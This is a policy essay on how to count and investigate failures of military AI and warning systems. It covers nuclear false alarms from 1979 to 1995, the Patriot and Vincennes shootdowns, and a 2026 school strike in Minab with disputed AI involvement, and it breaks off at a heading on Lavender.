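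The same is true of a separate bill from U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). Its definition of a "covered incident" deals mainly with theft, foreign interference, tampering and security flaws. It also covers concerning behaviour by a model, but only if nobody had already disclosed it to the Pentagon. This makes sense for an alert, since officials do not need to hear about a known problem every day, but calculating a failure rate requires counting every occurrence.

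The deployment rules in Gillibrand's bill do more for measurement. Before the Pentagon could use AI for a high-consequence task, such as supporting lethal targeting or running an autonomous weapon, it would need logs good enough for an investigation and a way to monitor the system continuously. It would also have to record the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail, so investigators could compare an event with what the developers had expected.

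Another part of the Senate's defence bill, Section 1643, would provide some of the missing denominators. It would require yearly briefings on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, including the number of daily users and how sessions divide among tasks such as planning and administration. The section is meant to track how well staff are adopting AI, so it would not require the Pentagon to report how often the answers were wrong. If the Pentagon combined these usage figures with incident reports, it could estimate a failure rate for planning work on the platform.

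None of these proposals was law on 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of a negotiated defence bill for fiscal 2027. The House, which had passed its own bill on 22 July, released a version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) shows that the two chambers had not settled everything. The Senate committee's announcement does not mention the AI provisions, so the final Act would need to be checked to see whether the repository, the House programme or the contractors' duties survived.

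The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has two sections that are easy to confuse with these proposals. One includes a "test and evaluation repository", but this belongs to the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, and a store of test data would not by itself record failures in service. The other concerns the availability of annual reports connected with the operational test office. The Pentagon had removed that office's unclassified reports from its website by July.

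### Why events go missing

Fear of blame is the most obvious reason people don't report incidents. An operator who approves the wrong target may end their career by reporting it, especially if no one else noticed. To deal with this problem in accident investigations, US military safety investigators can promise witnesses that the military will not use their statements to punish them, while a separate inquiry gathers evidence for legal action. A similar arrangement could cover AI incidents. Families of people killed in a mistaken strike may feel that the military has put its own learning ahead of justice, so the protection should not block the separate inquiry.

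Contractors have their own reasons to stay quiet, because a record of failures can lose them the next sale. They may also be the only ones with logs showing what the software did. The House draft would protect a person who reports in good faith from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone". Brown thinks this may protect contractors less than they hope, and suggests that they may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government. The limit is still sensible, because a company with complete protection could report a dangerous defect and then insist that the Pentagon keep buying the product. If the government owned automatic logs, it would depend less on suppliers to come forward.

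Secrecy can keep a report from people who could use it. Details of a targeting failure may reveal what a sensor can see, and details of a fault in a warning system may show an enemy how to fool it. These are good reasons to classify the details, but they rarely justify withholding everything. The Pentagon could publish yearly counts by severity and type of system, and give the full reports to cleared staff in Congress or the Government Accountability Office. Counts for a system used by only one or two units might still help an enemy, so some counts would have to cover broader groups. Secrecy inside the government is also a problem. If two programmes may not share reports, engineers on one cannot use the other's reports to find and fix the same fault in their own software.

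Better reporting also makes a system look worse. Suppose a system makes 50 serious errors in a year and crews report a tenth of them, so the record contains five. The next year, commanders encourage reporting and engineers fix some faults. The system makes 40 serious errors and crews report half of them, so the record contains 20. Recorded errors have quadrupled, although the system made a fifth fewer.

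A commander who expects criticism for a higher number of reports has a reason to discourage them. The risk of underreporting is greatest if a fixed number of voluntary reports automatically triggers a restriction, because crews who like the system can keep it by staying silent. Officials can reduce this incentive by basing such rules on automatic logs and independent checks of recordings, and using voluntary reports to find faults. They should also look more closely at a busy unit that reports nothing. One very serious report can still justify a halt, regardless of the total number of reports.

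### What public databases hold

Outsiders can consult several public collections of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, gathers reports of real or alleged harm involving AI, and of near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents and hazards in news articles.

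These collections include military cases, but the evidence for them varies. The AI Incident Database lists the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which is well documented. It also lists a neural network that was supposedly trained to spot tanks but learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones instead. People have told this story for decades to warn about bad training data, but the writer Gwern Branwen tried to trace it and concluded that it is probably an urban legend. A database entry is therefore a reason to look for the original evidence, and a count of entries could include events that never happened.

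The larger problem is that some incidents never reach the news. The two accidents with US Navy autonomous boats in 2025 became widely known because Reuters learned of them. A false alert that a warning crew dismissed in a minute would probably stay inside a classified system. Databases built on press reports will also tend to contain more failures from countries with a free press and from heavily covered wars than from secretive states. More entries for American systems than for Chinese ones would therefore not show that American systems fail more often.

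These databases also do not record how often armed forces used each system, so researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. They are more useful for finding kinds of failure that testers should look for. A well-documented case of a drone's software mistaking a civilian vehicle for a military one would be a good reason for every force with similar software to test for that error, even if nobody knew how often it had happened.

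## Reading nuclear false alarms and near misses

Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms since at least 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) describes that case and several later ones. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch. Officials have treated that record as evidence that the safeguards work, while critics attribute it to luck. The best-known cases are older than today's AI, but they show how people behave when a computer reports an attack.

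### How American warning worked

Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the US missile warning system after a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), explains that satellites looked for the heat of a missile's engine and radars then tracked the missile. A natural event that triggered one kind of sensor was unlikely to trigger the other. The data went to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup centre in Maryland and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received some sensor data directly, so their officers could compare it with NORAD's analysis.

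When a reading needed explaining, the four centres held a telephone conference at one of three levels. Hart and Goldwater counted how often officers reached each level.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers as well | 2 | 2 |
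| Missile attack | The president as well | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences all followed a physical signal or a change to the sensors. Computers and communications equipment could also send false information without any such signal. NORAD thought this happened two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of it before June 1980.

### November 1979: test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario appeared on NORAD's screens as a mass Soviet missile attack, and NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning on. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relayed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to the White House. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw within a minute that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, while the radars and satellites were working normally and showed none. A threat assessment conference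 dismissed the warning in less than six minutes.

Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that at least ten fighters took off, that the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him, and that missile launch crews received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told President Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown was much closer to the event, though he had reason to be reassuring.

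Newspapers blamed the false alarm on someone loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow sent its simulated attack to the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

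NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm it got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). In the meantime, Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. Less than four months later, during a simulation at a radar site not yet in service, the system again treated test data, this time a simulated target, as real, and NORAD convened a missile display conference (Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980)). The episode was minor, and the staff followed their procedures.

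The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter about the November alarm, and Washington replied dismissively. In a November 1979 State Department memo, the adviser Marshall Shulman warned that such alerts were not rare and that there was "complacency" about handling them.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

Early on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later many more. SAC called NORAD, which saw nothing. Even so, within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, then 220 that had supposedly already landed, according to another memo from Brown, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

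NORAD constantly sent the other centres a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages had begun replacing some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the false numbers they were sending.

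Officers had good reasons to doubt the warning. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and each centre saw something different. Hart and Goldwater found that every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong, yet the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false reading. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the delay from declassified records. One shows that NORAD judged the data false at 2.40 a.m., but nine minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference. That step led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. Hart and Goldwater describe the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous", since the officer could have ended the incident much earlier.

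Engineers then added a software check, and NORAD ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. The check did not catch the error at once, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. A conference dismissed the alarm within four minutes, but SAC took another 13 minutes to stand its crews down. GAO is probably wrong to list this as a threat assessment conference, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, puts the alarm below that level, and Hart and Goldwater leave it off their list.

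The lasting changes were simple. NORAD changed the format of the line check so that it no longer looked like an attack, began comparing outgoing messages with the original data, and installed a screen showing its staff what they were sending. SAC's duty officer, who previously had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, would now usually compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first. Brown admitted to Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and he wanted the repairs made with "a minimum of publicity".

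Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one of these alarms National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski took a call at 3 a.m. reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, and was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned the report was false. Gates's account is a second-hand recollection. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date fits a 3 a.m. call better, because Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m.

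### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported that the United States had launched several missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a tense time, with new American missiles about to arrive in Europe. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and clouds would interfere less. That night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system began operating. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that the Soviet Union had put the satellites into service before they were fully ready.

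The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. His regular job was working on the warning system's software, so he knew its weaknesses better than most officers. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that ground radar showed nothing.

Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, write that Soviet retaliation would otherwise have been "almost certain". What is known of Soviet procedure makes this doubtful. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels above Petrov would have assessed it. Soviet plans at the time relied on retaliating after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, so commanders who believed the warning would most likely have ordered their forces to a higher state of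 readiness. Forden is more worried and thinks a false report of hundreds of missiles might have led to a launch. Petrov could not have known what his superiors would do, and he made the right decision.

Forden writes that the Soviet Union apparently responded by launching satellites into a different orbit, so that at least one would always have a view free of glare.

### January 1995: a real rocket

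On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It flew away from Russia, but it looked to Russian radar crews like a submarine-launched missile that could explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the news had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects a Russian president with military advisers.

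No equipment malfunctioned. The radars correctly detected a rocket, but the people reading them lacked one fact. Forden writes that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack, but his own account gives reason to doubt this. Russian satellites were still watching the American missile fields around the clock, so Yeltsin's display must have shown that no mass attack was under way.

The United States responded with a plan for a joint centre in Moscow where it and Russia would share warning data. Forden doubts the centre's value because Russia would never trust the United States to report its own attack. He writes that, at most, the centre would have helped the notice of the rocket launch get through.

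### What an alarm says about the chance of attack

An alarm from a good warning system can still be almost certainly false. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would produce 100 false alarms and there would be one attack. The probability that an alarm means attack is

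(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1 per cent. Reducing false alarms to 1 day in 10,000 would raise it only to 9 per cent.

The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm and on what other sensors report. The table adds a second system that is equally accurate and fails independently of the first.

| Chance of attack that day | First system alone raises an alarm | Second system agrees | Second system sees nothing |
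|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, relations with Moscow were poor, but few people expected an attack that day, and the sensors showed no missiles. The same sensor readings would have been less reassuring in a severe crisis. Leaders can also overestimate the danger. Petrov's superiors had repeatedly told him to expect a massive American strike, and someone who believes that war is imminent will read every alarm as if it came during a severe crisis.

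The pattern of an alarm is also evidence of whether it is real. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. If only 1 attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms show so few, then seeing so few cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 50. The Norwegian rocket incident shows the weakness of this reasoning, because Russian crews feared an attack that would open with a single missile.

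### From false alarms to a risk of war

Because there has never been an accidental nuclear war, analysts divide the path from false alarm to launch into steps, much as in an event tree, and estimate the probability of each step.

In 1986, Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott studied false alarms during a crisis by comparing how often they occur and how long officers take to dismiss them with how long leaders have before missiles could land. Hart and Goldwater's figures can illustrate this method. In the first half of 1980 there were 69 conferences on possible threats, or an average of about 11 every 30 days. Suppose leaders have six minutes, and the time needed to dismiss an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few take much longer. If the average is m minutes, the chance that an alarm lasts longer than six minutes is e^(−6/m).

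The chance of at least one unresolved alarm in a 30-day crisis is about 3 per cent if alarms take an average of one minute to resolve, and about 43 per cent if they take two. Nobody can check the true average, yet one extra minute makes an unresolved alarm about 15 times as likely. Even then, the chance of war would be far below 43 per cent, because most such alarms would look nothing like a mass attack, and leaders might wait even if one did.

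Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a fuller model in 2013, covering the United States and Russia. They assumed that false alarms arrive at random, then estimated how many would reach each level of conference and how often leaders would launch. In one version a mistaken launch could happen at any time, and in another only during a crisis. Their estimates ranged from well under 0.1 per cent a year to several per cent. Even the low end is far above the limit of 1 in 10,000,000 that Saltini and Pan suggested.

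The width of those ranges is the most informative part of the result. In the 18 months Hart and Goldwater reviewed, there were four threat assessment conferences, and none became a missile attack conference. By the method used earlier for test results, this shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of such an escalation is below about 53 per cent per conference. There are no data on the last step, a leader's decision to launch. These models are therefore poor at estimating the actual risk of war. They are better for comparing policies, such as giving leaders more time to decide, because some of the guesses affect the estimates for both policies equally.

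### Safeguards or luck

Brown concluded after the 1979 alarm that "the systems worked as designed". Hart and Goldwater said much the same about June 1980, reporting that the electronics had failed, people had caught the error, and the country had in no way been close to nuclear war. GAO was more concerned, writing in its 1981 review that the false warnings nearly caused an international crisis and testifying four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

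In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tests two theories of dangerous technology against the nuclear record. High reliability theory holds that an organisation can run a hazardous system almost without accidents if it puts safety first, builds in backups, trains constantly and learns from mistakes. Normal accident theory, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen, however careful the staff are, in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and in which trouble spreads too fast to stop. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding more parts that interact.

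Sagan sided largely with the second theory. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the alarms might have ended worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment, or if relations had been extremely tense. He also argued that officials preferred to blame a chip or a tape rather than the design of the command system, which made it harder to learn from the failures. The June 1980 fault fits Perrow's description well, since the false warnings came from a message meant to confirm that the communication lines were working.

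The fact that no false alarm has led to nuclear war is only weak evidence that the safeguards are strong, and the details of each alarm are more useful. Suppose that weak safeguards would let 1 serious false alarm in 20 end in war, and strong ones 1 in 10,000. Even with weak safeguards, there would be an 81 per cent chance of four alarms passing without a war. Someone who initially thought weak and strong safeguards equally likely should, after four such alarms, still see a 45 per cent chance that the safeguards are weak.

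It is useful to know whether people caught an error by following the rules or by departing from them. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a higher-level call that would have brought in Brown and Brzezinski. The officer hesitated because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. The check against a second radar worked, which supports the optimists, but the written procedure would have escalated the alarm anyway.

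High reliability theory also predicts that fixes will last. The first fixes did badly, as the failures of March and 6 June 1980 show, but later ones seem to have done better. The National Security Archive cites Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. If the record is complete, this is consistent with the organisation having learned something from the earlier failures.

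Realistic drills would provide better evidence than any of these cases. Trainers could simulate a severe crisis, present crews with both attacks and false alarms from unfamiliar causes, and count how often crews mistook one for the other. If crews rarely made either mistake and improved with practice, that would support high reliability theory. Perrow's theory would look stronger if new combinations of faults kept causing mistakes. Full logs of minor alarms would also help.

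On the available evidence, the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that separate sensor data can expose a computer or communications fault in peacetime. They provide little evidence about the harder case of a false sensor reading during a crisis.

### What these alarms imply for AI

Better pattern recognition would not have prevented most of these failures. The 1980 fault was in the equipment that sent out the analysis, and the fix was a new message format and an extra screen. In 1979 NORAD needed to keep test data off a live system, and in 1995 the Russian crews needed a message from Norway. The 1983 alarm was the only one in which software misinterpreted sensor data. A machine-learning model might have made the same mistake if its training data had not included sunlight at that angle.

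*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that a warning is false. It would be trained on past false alarms and would draw on more than the technical data. Warning systems are already fast, so more speed would add little, but leaders lack help in doubting an alarm when everyone around them fears an attack.

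The idea is attractive because it makes doubt part of the procedure. Podvig suggests that an option on the officers' checklists to say they did not trust the machine might have helped in 1980. But the training data are a serious problem. Every nuclear attack warning so far has been false, so a program that always answered "false alarm" would be right about every past case. The famous cases are also few and had different causes. Training a program on the 1979 false alarm, which came from test data, would not have prepared it to recognize the 1980 one, which came from a faulty chip.

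Better data exists for the narrower task of telling a rocket from a natural source of heat, because a model could learn from ordinary missile tests and thousands of routine detections. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software of this kind for the US Space Force, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. AI could also look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. Neither use would show whether a real rocket was part of an attack, which was the question in 1995.

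A program that dismisses alarms would also be least reassuring when leaders most needed it. Suppose it correctly dismisses 90 per cent of false alarms but also dismisses 1 per cent of real attacks. With the warning system from the earlier example, if the chance of attack that day is 1 in 100,000, a dismissed alarm has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being real. If the chance of attack is 1 in 100, that rises to 10 per cent. The 1 per cent error rate would have to be estimated from simulated attacks, and an enemy who knew about the program could try to make a real attack look like a malfunction. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether officers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

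More dangerously, AI could merge NORAD's conclusion and the separate sensor data into one assessment, removing the comparison that exposed the American errors. Podvig points out that calling NORAD might not help if its staff did not know how the software had reached its answer. An AI check would be safer if it received its data by a separate route and identified the observation that contradicted the alarm, such as a working radar that detected nothing. An officer could verify that observation in seconds without understanding the model.

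Nazir and Imtiaz favour systems that slow down when their inputs look abnormal. A state that plans to launch before enemy missiles land would find that hard to accept. In 1980, SAC started bomber engines on weak evidence, which protected the aircraft and was easy to reverse, although a rival who noticed might have raised its own alert. As a compromise, commanders could allow such steps on an AI warning alone, but require both radar and satellite confirmation, by separate routes, before anything irreversible. None of the four alarms would have met that condition, but a real attack that began by destroying the radars might not meet it either.

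## Finding out what failed: the machine, the operator or the rules

Officers recognized the June 1980 alarm as false because they could compare NORAD's numbers with the underlying sensor data. Investigators need to make the same kind of comparison after a weapon hits the wrong target. They can learn little about the cause from the strike alone, because an outdated map, a poor model, a careless operator or an overly permissive rule can all lead to the same strike.

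### Separating the causes

The investigator first reconstructs, in order, what the sensors and databases contained, what the software concluded, what the operator saw and did, and what the orders allowed. They then change one element at a time and ask whether the strike would still have happened.

To check the software, engineers run the recorded data through the same version with the same settings. If the data were accurate and the answer is wrong, the software was at fault, even if nobody can explain why it gave that answer. If correcting the data makes the answer right, the data were at fault.

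To check the operator, trainers show the same screens at the same speed to other crews who do not know how the case ended. Accident investigators call this a substitution test. If one crew in ten makes the same mistake, the original operator probably had a lapse, but if eight in ten make it, replacing the operator would change little. To check the rules, the investigator asks whether someone who followed every instruction would still have fired.

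| What failed | Typical sign | Restriction likely to help | Response likely to miss the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software output | Accurate data give a wrong answer | Halt that version, or keep it out of the conditions where it errs | Retraining operators |
| Data | Corrected data give a right answer | Bar strikes on targets that nobody has checked recently | Replacing the model |
| One operator | Most other crews get it right | Require a second person's approval | Halting the software |
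| Screen or pace | Most other crews make the same mistake | Cap the number of targets per reviewer | Disciplining the operator |
| Rules | Everyone followed orders | Tighten the conditions for firing | Disciplining the operator |

Several rows often apply at once. For example, a database may list a school as a barracks, the software may rank it highly, and an operator may approve it without opening a recent photograph. Fixing any one of the three could prevent the strike, so it is more useful to ask which of them are also present in upcoming strikes than to argue over which was the real cause.

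The answer also changes how much a single failure counts against the software. Suppose a mistaken strike happens, and officials had previously thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the targeting model was dangerous. In a month of fighting, a dangerous model has a 50 per cent chance of causing a mistaken strike, and an acceptable one has a 1 per cent chance. Old data have a 20 per cent chance of causing one with either model.

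| What the inquiry finds | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause | 13% |
| The model erred | 72% |
| The data were wrong and the model did not err | 2.6% |

Officials with a standard of proof of 20 per cent should halt the model only in the second case.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In automatic mode, it can classify a radar contact and fire at it unless the crew intervenes. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. An American F-16 later fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt. Then, on 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

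The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published *Patriot System Performance*, a summary of its inquiry, in January 2005. The board judged that Patriot had done well against Iraq's ballistic missiles, but found three weaknesses behind the shootdowns.

One problem was identifying friendly aircraft. They carry a transponder that answers a coded radio query, but this system performed very poorly. Exercises had exposed the problem before the war, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. The batteries also lacked a shared picture of the airspace, because data did not pass reliably between them and other air-defence units.

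The third weakness was how crews used automation. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for the heavy missile attack Patriot was meant to face, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. If a system mistook 1 in 10,000 of those friendly flights for a missile, it would make about four such mistakes. Alongside the nine real missiles, nearly a third of the tracks it labelled as missiles would be friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft were the targets in 2 of Patriot's 11 actual engagements.

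A British board of inquiry found in 2004 that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered missiles from around the world. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, and its crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules, which let them fire in self-defence. Their training covered generic threats but did little to help them spot a false alarm. On this evidence, disciplining the crew would have left almost every cause in place.

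The first restriction did not work. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), Patriot units kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost, so they could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April a battery's equipment showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired at once. The new rule had added a human step but left the software able to fire without further approval.

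The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that crews were still not getting the training the automation required. Watching a system that is nearly always right, and stepping in within seconds when it is wrong, takes more expertise than operating it by hand.

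### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed they were firing at an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could test that belief because Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded its data. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members had reported that it was descending and sending a military code, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide. Fogarty concluded that the equipment had probably picked up the military code from another aircraft, on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, because an operator had not moved the search area to follow the airliner. He thought stress, fixation on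 the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part.

Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly, so a more accurate radar would not have saved it. But the crew was not solely to blame. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a smaller display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty recommended changing this. Some later analysts also point out that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, and that its old number went to a distant aircraft that was descending. If an operator looked up the old number, they may have read that aircraft's altitude instead.

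The rules also mattered, because American captains in the Gulf did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. An Iraqi missile had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before. Most of the USS Vincennes' radio warnings were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, so its silence looked more suspicious than it was.

The nearby frigate USS Sides provided a rough substitution test, because its captain followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. This suggests that the Vincennes crew could have read the situation correctly, although the Sides was not in the middle of a gun battle. Afterwards the Navy funded research into how crews make decisions under stress, which fits the evidence much better than halting Aegis would have.

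### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate. A United Nations mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States was responsible and had not done everything feasible to verify the target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Congress in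 May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. The UN mission asked to meet US officials but got no reply, so it had to judge their precautions without their account.

The target data were years out of date. The school was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a wall separated the two by 2016, according to an Amnesty International satellite analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had a website. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency caused the mistake.

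Press accounts differ on why the old data was still in use. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share information. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites unnamed sources who said senior commanders bypassed database warnings about badly outdated intelligence for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the warnings were built into the platform for developing targets.

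Both accounts could be true, since a general warning that an entry is old is different from a note that the building is now a school. But they call for different remedies. Connecting the databases would keep such a note from being lost. The software would also have to block a strike until someone had looked at a recent image, because commanders in a hurry had already clicked past alerts.

AI's role is much less clear. Officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. No published finding shows that Maven proposed the school as a target. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. It also said that Claude, the Anthropic language model that works with Maven, does not directly create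 targets, but The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 on the first day. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from old information, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also found no sign that a chatbot played a decisive part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that CENTCOM declined to discuss AI's role.

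Even if no model made an error, AI may have contributed to the strike by speeding up targeting. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Semafor writes that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window for checking targets. If Maven produced targets faster than anyone could recheck them, the pace helped cause the strike. An investigator could test this by comparing how long reviewers spent on each target, and how often they asked for new images, with and without Maven.

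Policy choices may have removed another safeguard. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, and that the administration lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. Their opinion is informed, but it concerns the past year's operations as a whole and does not show that the programme would have caught this error.

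The documents that could settle these questions remain secret. CNN's sources say that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report in April, and that CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what witnesses had told investigators. By early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the imagery and intelligence. One US official said that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold them back until after the 3 November elections. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November.

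People outside the inquiry therefore know that the strike was a mistake but have only a partial account of its cause, which puts them close to the first row of the earlier calculation. Every published version of events supports a rule against striking fixed targets without recent imagery. The case for halting Maven depends on facts that the Pentagon has not released.

### Lavender and a 10 per cent error rate

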